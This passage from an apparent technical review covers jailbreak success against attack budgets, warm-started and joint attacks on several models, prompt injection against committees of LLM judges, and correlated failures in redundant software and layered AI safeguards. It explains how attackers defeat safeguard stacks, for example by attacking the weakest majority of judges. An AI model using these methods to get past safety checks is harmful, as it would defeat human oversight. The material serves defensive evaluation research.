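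False positives also accumulate over many tries. If a judge wrongly counts 1 percent of harmless replies as successful attacks, a model that never complies will appear broken on 63 percent of requests after 100 tries at each. The choice of judge also mattered when Feng and colleagues made 1,000 random changes to each request to Llama 3.1 8B. One judge found at least one success on 98 percent of requests and another on 88 percent.

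### How success grows with the budget

A success-against-budget curve shows the share of requests an attacker has broken after each number of tries. Two models can have the same success rate at one point and very different rates later. Suppose every request to model A has a 5 percent chance of success per try, while half the requests to model B have a 10 percent chance and the other half have none. A single try succeeds 5 percent of the time on either model. After 100 tries, the attacker has broken more than 99 percent of requests to A, but only 50 percent of those to B.

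*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the shape of such curves. If each try at a request succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that *k* tries all fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which falls exponentially. But the average over many requests often falls much more slowly, roughly in proportion to *k*⁻ᵇ for some constant *b*. This happens when enough requests have a very small *p*, because the attacker keeps failing on these long after succeeding on the easy ones. Llama 3 8B was an exception, with no such group of very hard requests, and the attacker succeeded on every request within the budget.

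Researchers can use this pattern to predict the success rate after many tries from the results of fewer tries. With 100 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted success rates at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler calculation, which treated each request's observed success rate as its true probability, was off by 12 points.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) finds that *b* drifts as the number of tries grows, rather than staying constant. Biroli instead assigns each request a barrier *E*, such that a single random perturbation succeeds with an average probability of about e⁻ᴱ. Across requests, the barriers are roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 2.75 and a standard deviation of 1.89 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 3.07 and 0.55 for Qwen2.5 3B. The means are similar, but Llama has many more very easy and very hard requests.

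With these values, one try succeeds on about 20 percent of requests to Llama and 5 percent of requests to Qwen. With ten tries, the rates rise to just over half for Llama and about 40 percent for Qwen. With 100 tries, Qwen is more susceptible, at about 97 percent compared with 86 percent for Llama. An evaluator who stopped where the curves cross, somewhere between 10 and 100 tries, would conclude that the two models were equally susceptible.

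These figures don't show which of the two models is safer, because Biroli adjusted the perturbation strength separately for each model. The theory also covers only independent random tries, not iterative methods such as PAIR.

The ranking of attack methods can also change with the number of tries. On GPT-4.1 mini, the random changes that Feng and colleagues tested did worse than the trained attacker model on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth. A test with one try and a test with 15 would therefore produce different results for which method the model is more susceptible to.

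### Warm starts

An exploit that fails on a new model can still be a useful starting point for a new search. This is called a warm start, and it falls between relying on transfer and searching from scratch.

Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, measured how much work a warm start saves on image classifiers. They computed an adversarial example using several source models and tried it on the target with one query. If it failed, they started a query-based search from it. For comparison, they ran the same search from the original image.

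Dividing the number of queries in the fresh search by the number in the seeded search gives a measure between transfer and shared susceptibility. A ratio of 1 means that the old exploit saved no queries, and a ratio below 1 means that starting from it took more queries than starting fresh. The higher the ratio, the more of the first search carried over. The limiting case is direct transfer, where the seeded search takes a single query.

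The table gives this ratio for the average number of queries per success, excluding exploits that worked unchanged. AutoZOOM and NES are search methods. The robust classifiers had undergone adversarial training. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Target classifier | Exploits that worked unchanged (%) | Fresh-to-seeded ratio, AutoZOOM | Fresh-to-seeded ratio, NES |
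|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 62.8 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 63.6 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 3.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, robust | 10.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MNIST, robust | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

On MNIST, AutoZOOM needed 3,248 queries per success from scratch and 770 with a warm start. On ImageNet, only 3.4 percent of the exploits transferred, but starting from the failed ones still reduced the number of queries by 31 percent with AutoZOOM and 21 percent with NES. The robust MNIST classifier had almost the same transfer rate, but there the failed exploits saved almost no queries. The transfer rate alone would not have shown this difference. The two cases are not perfectly comparable, however, because the ImageNet attacks had to produce a particular wrong label, while any wrong label counted as success on the robust classifiers.

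Suya and colleagues suspected that robust and ordinary classifiers have different weaknesses, so they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with robust source models. Transfer to the robust target rose from 10.1 to 40.7 percent. The total saving in queries, which here includes direct transfers, rose from 3.8 to 20.5 percent with AutoZOOM and from 0.7 to 32.1 percent with NES. The benefit of an earlier search, like the transfer rate, therefore depends on which model the search was run on.

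There is some evidence that warm starts help between language models too. In *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) used gradient search to find a general suffix on one model and then adapted it to another. They allowed 500 steps in total, the same as for a fresh search. On new requests to Llama 2, a fresh search succeeded 19.5 percent of the time, while searches that started on one of three other models succeeded 25.2 to 29.6 percent of the time.

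Part of this gain came from splitting the search into two stages. When both stages ran on Llama 2, the success rate was 39.0 percent, so starting on another model worked better than an ordinary search but worse than running both stages on Llama 2. On Mistral, where the fresh search succeeded 84.4 percent of the time, two of the three starts from other models lowered the rate. An attacker who already has a suffix from the first model would need fewer than the experiment's 500 steps, which include finding that suffix.

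These results do not give a ratio of attack effort for today's chatbots, because an attacker who sees only text replies lacks the access that each study relied on. Suya and colleagues assumed that the target returned a numerical score for every possible label, and Liu and colleagues needed the target's weights.

The ratio would still be worth measuring, because it determines how much work each additional model adds. With a ratio of 4, breaking the second model in the earlier example would take less than 2 hours instead of 7, for a total of about 9 hours instead of 14.

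## One input built to defeat several models at once

When two models must both approve the same payment, an attacker needs one input that defeats both. A joint attack searches for such an input by scoring every candidate on all the models. Breaking the models one after the other, even with a warm start, produces a separate input for each.

### The combined objective

A search on model A gives each candidate *x* a loss, *L*ᴀ(*x*), which falls as A comes closer to complying. A common choice is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that A assigns to a compliant answer. A joint attack on *k* models minimises the sum of their losses:

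*L*(*x*) = *L*₁(*x*) + *L*₂(*x*) + … + *L*ₖ(*x*).

Adding log probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so a candidate scores well only if no model gives the target output a very low probability. Suppose one candidate gives that output a probability of 0.9 on model A and 0.001 on model B, and another gives it 0.3 on both. A search on A alone keeps the first candidate, but a joint search keeps the second, because 0.3 × 0.3 is a hundred times as large as 0.9 × 0.001. An attacker who sees only the models' replies can do something similar with a judge's scores, for example by ranking candidates by their lowest score on any model.

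### Why failed transfer does not rule out a joint attack

Each model has a set of inputs that break it. A search on model A finds an input in A's set but isn't steered toward those that also break model B, so the result transfers to B only if it happens to be in both sets.

Say that 10,000 of 10 million possible inputs break model A and 10,000 break model B. If the failures are independent, one input in a million breaks both, or about ten in total. A search that is equally likely to end at any input that breaks A will find one of those ten one time in a thousand. A researcher who collected 100 exploits on A this way and tried them on B would see no transfer about 90 percent of the time. A search against both models at once might still find one of the ten.

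So even independent failures do not protect against an attacker who searches for one input that breaks both models. Independence determines how often a random input breaks both, but this attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. A failed joint search is better evidence of safety than failed transfer, but it isn't proof, because a larger search budget might have found such an input.

### Images that break eight models

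In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) ran joint attacks on a large scale, using more than 40 open-weight vision-language models, 18 of which they built themselves. A vision-language model reads images and text and replies in text. Developers usually build one by joining an image-processing network to a language model through a small connecting network.

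The researchers used the models' weights to adjust an image until the models became likely to give harmful answers to a set of requests. They then tested the image on requests they hadn't used to make it, and used Claude 3 Opus to rate how harmful and useful the replies were.

In the first experiment, they attacked 30 models one at a time. Every search found an image that worked on its target model in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the underlying language model had received safety training. The images had little or no effect on any other model, even one that shared the same image-processing network or language model.

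In earlier work, attacking several source models together sometimes improved transfer, so the researchers next computed one image for each of three sets of eight models. Each image broke all eight models in its set and none outside it. The search took about as many steps for eight models as for one and reached about the same loss. Each step has to run all eight models, so the total computation was probably about eight times as great, growing roughly in proportion to the number of models. A defender relying on the multiplication argument would hope for exponential growth.

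This experiment separates transfer from joint vulnerability more clearly than any other discussed here. A transfer test between two of the models would have suggested that they had almost nothing in common, yet one image defeated both of them and six others. However, the models were easy targets, so the result doesn't show that eight well-defended models would be as easy to defeat. Schaeffer and colleagues note that building a vision-language model can unintentionally remove the language model's safety training.

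Some attacks transferred between near-copies. Four models started from identical weights, and the only difference between them was that three received extra training data. An image computed on the first raised the judge's score on the others from about 15 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, compared with about 87.5 percent on the first. Transfer also faded as a single model continued training. An image computed after one pass through the training data had little effect after three passes, when the score was about 40 percent, compared with about 30 percent without an attack. The attack failed completely on an otherwise identical model whose developers had trained the connecting network in a separate first stage.

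The researchers then attacked sets of one, two and eight near-copies of a target, leaving the target itself out of the search. Transfer improved as the set grew, and with eight near-copies it came close to the maximum for every target except the model with two-stage training.

Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that transferable image attacks are impossible. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated searches, which might have given very different results. They also cite a 2024 study by Niu and colleagues that reported transfer between open-weight models, but note important differences between its experiments and their own.

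They tentatively suggest that an image gives the search too much freedom. A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 can take about 10¹⁰⁴ forms, while a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels can take about 10 to the power of 1.9 million. With so many possible images, a search can find one that works on eight models but not on a ninth. This is compatible with Gupta and colleagues' explanation that image exploits depend on each model's internal coordinates.

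A rough calculation shows how much the number of possible inputs could matter. Suppose one input in 10¹⁵ breaks each of eight models, and the models fail independently, so that one input in 10¹²⁰ breaks all eight. We would expect to find no such input among the 10¹⁰⁴ suffixes, but an astronomical number among the images. This suggests that results for images may be a poor guide to joint attacks on text. It does not prove that text is safe, because real failures are not independent and attackers can write longer texts.

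### Image classifiers trained to fail differently

Before researchers turned to language models, they tried to build groups of image classifiers that would not share weaknesses. Such a group, called an ensemble, combines its members' predictions into one answer. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, trained the members to agree on the correct class but differ in the probabilities they gave to the wrong ones. A change to an image that pushed one member towards a particular wrong answer would then be less likely to push the others towards it.

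On CIFAR-10, the ensemble reportedly classified 48.4 percent of images correctly under attacks that could change each pixel by at most 1 percent of its range. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) suspected that the original attacks had stopped too early. When they took larger steps and let the search run until it stopped improving, accuracy fell to 10 percent. Repeating the search from different starting points lowered it to 7 percent. A different kind of search, repeated on the images the ensemble still classified correctly, reduced it to zero.

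They tested two other ensembles, limiting the change to each pixel to about 3 percent of the pixel range. In one, by Verma and Swami, each member learned a different way of dividing the classes into two groups, and the ensemble chose the class that best matched the members' combined answers. The new attack reduced its accuracy from the reported 57 percent to less than 5 percent. The original attack had failed largely because of numerical instability in the code, not because the members were diverse.

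The other ensemble, by Sen and colleagues, took a majority vote among three networks that stored their numbers with different precision. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' predicted probabilities and searched for an image that would defeat the average. This simple joint attack reduced accuracy to 1.5 percent. The original evaluation had reported 13.5 percent accuracy under an attack that could change each pixel about three times as much.

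Later ensembles reduced transfer between members. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, altered images to exploit the fragile features that one member had learned, then trained the other members to classify those images correctly. In an ensemble of three, only 3 to 6 percent of the exploits that broke one member also broke another, compared with 60 to 70 percent for the method of Pang and colleagues. Yet each member still had weaknesses, and Yang and colleagues described the ensemble's accuracy as "still quite low" when the attacker could inspect and attack all its members together.

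*TRS* (2021) gives a mathematical reason why low transfer isn't enough. For each classifier, the gradient of the loss is the direction in which a small change to the image does the most damage. If two classifiers' gradients are at right angles, a small step along one has almost no effect on the other, so an exploit computed on one may not transfer. But a joint attacker can step halfway between them. If the gradients have equal length and the cosine of the angle between them is *S*, this step has

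√((1 + *S*)/2)

times as much effect on each classifier as a step of the same size aimed at that classifier alone. For gradients at right angles, *S* is 0 and the factor is 0.71. With eight classifiers whose gradients are all at right angles to each other, the factor is 1/√8, or 0.35, so the attacker needs a change about 2.8 times as large. Diversity makes the attack harder, but doesn't prevent it.

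The calculation applies only to small steps. If a classifier's gradient changes sharply from one image to the next, measuring it at the original image is little help in predicting the effect of a larger step. *TRS* therefore proposes training ensembles to have gradients that are dissimilar across models and smooth, meaning slow to change. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that each ensemble classified correctly under a standard gradient attack on the whole ensemble, for two limits on how much the attacker could change each pixel.

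| Ensemble | Limit of 1% of the pixel range | Limit of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 9.0 | 0.1 |
| Dissimilar gradients only | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DVERGE | 37.1 | 10.5 |
| TRS | 50.5 | 15.1 |

Some of the gain from diversity remained, but it shrank rapidly as the attacker gained more freedom. These accuracy figures are probably too high. At the 1 percent limit, the attack left the method of Pang and colleagues with 9 percent accuracy, while Tramèr and colleagues had reduced it to zero with a more thorough search. A similar search might also lower the figures for DVERGE and TRS. The gain also depended on the type of attack. Another attack method, at its stronger setting, reduced DVERGE to zero and TRS to 0.1 percent.

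A more recent defence combined predictions from different layers of one classifier rather than from separate classifiers. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, reduced the defence's accuracy from 62 to 11 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 48 to 14 percent on the harder CIFAR-100.

### A committee of language-model judges

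Maloyan's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, reports much better results for mixed groups of language models. Maloyan studied models that judge the quality of submitted text. An attacker tries to manipulate the verdict by planting text in the submission or in the judge's instructions. The attack succeeds if it changes the score by at least two points or reverses a comparison between two answers.

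The strongest attack was an evolutionary search that used up to 1,000 queries to the target model, repeatedly recombining and revising its most successful candidates. The table shows how often it succeeded. Each committee decided by majority vote among models of different designs. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) first reported the committee results, so the models in those committees are now old.

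| Judge | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.2 |
| GPT-4 | 45.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 42.9 |
| Committee of three | 39.4 |
| Committee of five | 26.8 |
| Committee of seven | 19.3 |

Maloyan concludes that committees of five to seven models cut attack success by 47 to 55 percentage points. That is the improvement over Gemma 3 4B, the weakest judge. Compared with Claude 3 Opus, the strongest, the reduction is 16 points for five models and 24 for seven. The committee of three did only 3.5 points better than Claude 3 Opus, which is within the margin of error. Replacing Gemma 3 4B with Claude 3 Opus would give more than half the benefit of the seven-model committee without any voting.

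The attacker also appears to have optimised against single models. The search algorithm takes one target model as input and scores every candidate on it. Maloyan says the committee succeeded because an attack tailored to one model transfers only partly to the others. Neither publication describes a search that scored candidates by the committee's verdict, and Maloyan and Namiot leave open how well the defences would hold up against attackers who adapt to them. The 19.3 percent figure is therefore best read as the rate at which exploits transferred to a majority of the committee, and a joint attack could succeed more often.

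The published figures support this reading. If the committee consisted of the five judges in the table, and each input fooled each judge independently at the rate shown, at least three of the five would be fooled 66 percent of the time. The reported rate is 26.8 percent, so the inputs probably fooled most members much less often than inputs tailored to those members would have.

The same calculation shows that voting can raise the failure rate. The hypothetical committee fails more often than the average judge in the table, which fails 59 percent of the time. According to the Condorcet jury theorem, a majority becomes more reliable as a group grows if its members err independently and each is right more than half the time. Under this attack, only GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were right more than half the time. Maloyan acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover the committee results and suggests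 that differences between the models made their errors less correlated. In preliminary experiments, committees drawn from a single model family gained less, but Maloyan does not measure the difference precisely.

Under a majority vote, a joint attacker also needs to fool only three of the five judges, and can choose the weakest three. In this hypothetical committee, those would be the two Gemma models and Llama. All three are open-weight, so the attacker could run a joint gradient search on them and never query GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus. If the system accepted a submission only when all five judges agreed, the attacker would have to fool the strongest judges too.

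### What makes a joint attack difficult

A joint gradient search needs the weights of every model it targets. For a closed model, the attacker must use a surrogate good enough for the exploit to transfer. In the image experiments, only near-copies of the target were good enough. Text surrogates can be less similar to the target, but they are unreliable. The suffix that Zou and colleagues computed jointly on Vicuna and Guanaco worked on nearly half of requests to GPT-3.5 but almost never on Claude 2.

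Compromising between models is also harder with text, because a search can try a value between two pixel values but not between two words. If one replacement word works best on A and another works best on B, the search has to find a third that works reasonably well on both, and there may not be one.

Models can also have different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, so the same string might be six tokens for one model and eight for another. Each model's gradient estimates the effect of replacing tokens from its own vocabulary, so the attacker can't simply add the two gradients together. This problem didn't arise with Vicuna and Guanaco because both are based on Llama and use the same tokenizer. When the tokenizers differ, the attacker can propose complete texts and score each one on every model, as an attacker without access to the weights would do anyway.

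Such a search can take many attempts if it gets little guidance. In the earlier example, each proposal had a 3 percent chance of working on a model, and 90 proposals gave a 94 percent chance of at least one success. If a proposal must work on two such models, and the models fail independently, its chance of success is 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.09 percent. Ninety proposals then give only about an 8 percent chance of at least one success, and the attacker needs about 3,000 to reach 94 percent. Breaking the two models separately would take 90 proposals for each, or 180 in total.

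Feedback can reduce this effort. An attacker who learns that a candidate input has fooled one model can keep the part that worked and revise the rest for the other. An operator can make this harder by returning only the combined decision, so the attacker can't tell which model refused.

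## Calculating and measuring whether failures are independent

If two models each fail independently on 3 percent of an attacker's proposals, the attacker needs about 3,000 proposals to have a good chance of finding one that defeats both. If their failures have a correlation of only 0.2, about 400 are enough. Anyone who relies on two models therefore needs to know the correlation. The methods for calculating it come from 1980s research on redundant software.

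### From correlation to joint failure

Give each model a score for every input, 1 if the input defeats it and 0 if not. The average score is the model's failure rate, *p*₁ or *p*₂. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both models fail, so the average product is the joint failure rate. The covariance of the scores is the difference between this rate and *p*₁*p*₂, the rate under independence. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of the two scores, √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) and √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)), gives their correlation, *r*. Rearranging,

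joint failure rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

This is true of any two models tested on the same inputs, whatever makes them fail. Suppose both models fail on 30 percent of inputs and *r* is 0.6. The joint failure rate is then

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.21 = 0.216,

compared with 0.09 under independence. The second model still helps, because 0.216 is less than 0.3. But it stops only 28 percent of the inputs that defeat the first model, and under independence it would stop 70 percent.

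Correlation matters more when failures are rare.

| Failure rate of each model | Joint rate if independent | Joint rate if *r* = 0.1 | Joint rate if *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.0060 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0006 |

If two models each fail on 30 percent of inputs, a correlation of 0.1 between their failures only slightly raises the chance that both fail. If each fails on one input in a thousand, the same correlation makes joint failure about 100 times as likely as it would be if the failures were independent and their rates could simply be multiplied.

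A low correlation can also mislead when the two failure rates are very different. Suppose one model fails on 3 percent of inputs and the other on 74 percent. Even if the second model fails on every input that the first fails on, *r* is only about 0.10.

### Programs that failed together

In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program to the same specification, and the system acts on the majority's output. Its advocates expected the programs to fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 programs written by students at two American universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and accepted a program only after it had passed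 200 tests.

They then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its output with that of a trusted reference program. Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

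The shared faults found in a preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so common training at one university does not explain them. For example, some students checked whether three points lay on a straight line by calculating the angle at one of the points, but forgot that the angle could be 180 degrees as well as zero. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did.

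About half of the faults affected two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing may catch unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. They did not conclude that N-version programming is useless. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that in the same experiment, groups of three programs that decided by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, but some groups were less reliable than some single programs.

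Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to AI coding agents that used models from several vendors. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the acceptance test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed, so the rest must have averaged about 416 failures, slightly more than the average single program.

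### Why difficulty makes failures coincide

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown mathematically that programs can fail together even if their authors work in complete isolation. Let *θ*(*x*) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input *x*. Two separately written programs both fail on *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)², so on any given input their failures are independent. Averaged over all inputs, however, the joint failure rate is

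average of *θ*² = *p*² + variance of *θ*,

where *p* is the average of *θ*, or the failure rate of a typical program. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, the programs fail together more often than independence predicts.

The same reasoning applies to AI models and harmful requests. Suppose that half of all requests defeat each of two models with probability 0.9, and the other half do so with probability 0.1. Each model then fails half the time overall, so independence would give a joint failure rate of 0.25. The actual rate is

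0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41.

The extra 0.16 is the variance of *θ*, and the correlation is 0.16/0.25, or 0.64. Yet for any particular request, the failure of one model does not affect the probability that the other fails. The correlation arises because a request that makes the first model fail is probably from the more dangerous half, which raises the probability that the second model also fails from 0.5 to 0.82.

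Even slight variation in difficulty between inputs can make a calculation that assumes independence inaccurate for rare failures. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs that all succeed on about 99 percent of inputs, while between 1 and 10 percent of the programs fail on each of the remaining inputs. A vote among five programs would reduce the failure rate about a hundredfold, but a calculation that assumed independence would predict a reduction of more than 100,000-fold.

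Their result assumes that every program comes from the same development process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to programs developed by different methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The joint failure rate becomes

*p*ᴀ*p*ʙ + covariance of *θ*ᴀ and *θ*ʙ.

The covariance is negative if inputs that are difficult for one method tend to be easy for the other. Suppose that in the example above, the requests that defeat model A with probability 0.9 defeat model B with probability 0.1, and vice versa. Each model still fails half the time, but the joint failure rate is 0.09, well below the 0.25 expected under independence.

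This is the best theoretical argument for mixing models from different developers, but Littlewood and colleagues caution that nobody can yet justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system. The covariance was positive in Knight and Leveson's data, and their one negative example comes from a rather contrived experiment with deliberately inserted errors. They expect different methods to differ at least somewhat in which problems are difficult for them. If so, mixing two equally reliable methods should still give a lower joint failure rate than using one of them twice.

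The methods also have to be similarly reliable for the mixture to help. Suppose models built by method A fail with probability 0.2 on half of all requests and never fail on the other half. Models built by method B fail with probability 0.3 on the first half and 0.9 on the second. The covariance is negative, but because B fails more often overall, one model of each kind gives a joint failure rate of 0.03, compared with 0.02 for two separately trained models from method A.

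Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, note that some kinds of testing improve individual programs but also make them less diverse. Patching different developers' models against the same published jailbreaks might have a similar effect.

### Three measurements of the same safeguards

These theories assume that inputs come from a fixed distribution, but an attacker can search for inputs that expose a shared weakness. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore measured how combinations of safeguards fail when an attacker knows about the safeguards and searches for ways around them. They used 100 harmful requests and two open-weight models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B, and repeated each search three times with different random choices.

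They tested seven safeguards:

- a guard model, which classifies prompts and replies as safe or unsafe;
- a likelihood filter, which blocks text that the protected model finds improbable;
- a token-anomaly check, which looks for unusual patterns in the text;
- two probes, which look for signs of harm in an early and a middle layer of the protected model;
- a system prompt that encourages refusal;
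- an aggregator, which runs the model on several slightly altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote.

The study's main attack was an evolutionary search. Its other attack used an attacker model to rewrite prompts, as PAIR does. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded on Vicuna, out of 300 for each combination.

| Safeguard around Vicuna | Evolutionary search | Attacker model |
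|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 22 |
| System prompt | 75 | 7 |
| Early-layer probe | 75 | 21 |
| Token-anomaly check | 74 | 24 |
| Middle-layer probe | 73 | 21 |
| Likelihood filter | 72 | 24 |
| Aggregator | 65 | 19 |
| Guard model | 3 | 19 |

Alotaibi and Ahmed turn their three questions about combined safeguards into three quantities:

- Separate-attack overlap is the extent to which fresh searches against two safeguards succeed on the same requests.
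- Same-input failure is how often one input gets past both safeguards. This is the joint failure rate in the identity above.
- Assembled-stack failure is how often an attacker succeeds against all the safeguards working together, when any one of them can block the attack.

None of these determines the others. As with chatbots A and B, the overlap can be complete while the rate of same-input failure is zero. There can also be no overlap even though every exploit found would work on both safeguards, for example if one search happens to succeed on requests 1 to 50 and the other on requests 51 to 100.

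The assembled stack is another case, because it faces a joint attack and its safeguards can affect each other. For example, if one safeguard alters the prompt, the next may process different text than it would alone.

### The repeat-run baseline

To interpret the overlap between safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed first measured how consistently an attack succeeded on the same requests. They compared the three runs of the evolutionary search against Vicuna without any safeguard, so any correlation between runs came only from the model, the requests, the attack and the judge. The lists of requests on which the runs succeeded had pairwise correlations of 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, averaging 0.62.

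Excluding the guard model, the 15 pairs of safeguards had correlations from 0.49 to 0.65. No pair was distinguishable from the baseline, two runs of the attack against an undefended model. Only five pairs exceeded it, by at most 0.026, and a typical 95 percent confidence interval for a pair was 0.34 wide. Without the baseline, the correlations would look like evidence of shared weaknesses.

This does not mean that the safeguards failed independently, because independent failures would have given correlations near zero. The baseline is also close to the highest correlation the experiment could have shown, because the randomness that lowers agreement between two runs on one target also lowers it between two safeguards. When Alotaibi and Ahmed corrected for this, the 15 correlations rose to between 0.94 and 1.08. Perfect agreement is 1, and values above 1 come from noise in the correction. So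 there was no sign of diversity among these six safeguards either. The likely reason is that most of them did almost nothing against the evolutionary search, so the attacker effectively faced the same unprotected model each time.

The six pairs that included the guard model had much lower correlations, from 0.01 to 0.11. But the guard model failed so rarely against this attack that the correlations could hardly have exceeded 0.10 to 0.13, even if every request that got past it also got past the other safeguard. The low correlations are therefore weak evidence that the guard model failed on different requests from the other safeguards.

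### How much of the overlap comes from difficulty

Alotaibi and Ahmed then asked how much of the overlap came from differences in difficulty between requests, the cause that Eckhardt and Lee had identified. They used each request's success rate against undefended Vicuna as a measure of its difficulty, and calculated the correlation that remained after accounting for it. The average correlation across the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71 percent. The drop was 48 percent when they used the attacker model instead, and 34 percent for the evolutionary search on Llama 2.

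Explaining the correlation this way does not reduce the risk. If two safeguards fail on the same requests, the attacker gets past both, whether the cause is a similarity in their design or a weakness in the model they protect. Knight and Leveson made the same point about programs, since users care only whether the programs fail together. The original correlation is therefore the one to use when calculating risk. The remaining correlation of 0.171 helps to show whether two particular safeguards have anything more in common, and so whether replacing one with a different design might help.

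### The undefended control

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured same-input failure by collecting the final prompts from eight searches, one against each safeguard and one against undefended Vicuna. They sent all 800 prompts to every safeguard and, as a control, to undefended Vicuna.

The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of 1.00 because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts, and both passed on Vicuna's own replies. Each also had a correlation of 1.00 with the undefended model. Without that control, the researchers could have mistaken two inactive safeguards for two that shared a weakness. The token-anomaly check and the middle-layer probe were nearly as inactive, blocking 7 and 30 prompts, while the guard model blocked 786.

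A safeguard can block many inputs and still provide little protection. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but almost all of those would have failed anyway, and its results had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the undefended model.

The likelihood filter blocked every prompt that contained a suffix computed by gradient search, but none of the fluent prompts from the evolutionary search. Measuring its diversity against only one of these attacks would give little information about its diversity against the other.

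### Attacking the whole stack

An operator who has tested each safeguard separately might predict that the whole stack will fail only on requests where every separate attack succeeded. For the six safeguards other than the guard model, the predicted failure rate was 47 percent of requests, but when Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the assembled stack, it failed on 57 percent. The stack still did better than its strongest single safeguard, which failed on 65 percent, but the improvement was less than half of what was predicted. On Llama 2, the predicted rate was 1.3 percent and the measured rate was 6.3 percent.

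Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards, but chance in the separate searches could account for much of it. Consider two runs of the attack against undefended Vicuna. Each succeeds on 74 percent of requests, and their correlation is 0.62. By the identity, both succeed on

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67

of requests. Treating these runs as tests of two safeguards would lead to a prediction of 67 percent for the stack, although no safeguards exist and the attack really succeeds 74 percent of the time. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of safeguards. For the three pairs without the aggregator, the predictions were 65 to 67 percent and the measured rates were 72 to 76 percent, a gap of roughly the size that chance would produce. Requiring success in six separate runs should widen it further.

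The full stack's responses to harmless requests, which involved no random search, are clearer evidence of interaction. Vicuna alone refused 8 of 100 requests. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, at least one caused a refusal on 60. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. An operator who only tested the safeguards separately would have underestimated how many harmless requests the full stack refused.

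With the guard model included, the stack failed on 2.3 percent of harmful requests, but the guard model alone failed on only 3 percent, so the experiment could not show whether the other six safeguards added any protection.

The guard model's strength also depended on the attack. Its failure rate was 3 percent against the evolutionary search and 19 percent against the attacker model, although the attacker model tried only about one-thirtieth as many candidate prompts. The guard flagged most of the evolutionary search's prompts as jailbreak attempts, but often classified the attacker model's rewritten requests as harmless. With no safeguard, the attacker model succeeded 22 percent of the time, so the guard gave little protection against it. The study may slightly understate that protection, because searches against a safeguard started from prompts already refined on the undefended model.

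The system prompt showed the opposite pattern, making no difference to the evolutionary search but cutting the attacker model's success rate from 22 to 7 percent. A developer who tested only one kind of attack would have chosen the wrong safeguard for the other.

### What the study leaves open

The study's main limitation is that it compares safeguards around one model, not models from different developers. All seven safeguards protected the same network and so shared its weaknesses. Models from two developers might have less in common, but they might also share weaknesses that this experiment could not detect, for example because they learned from similar text.

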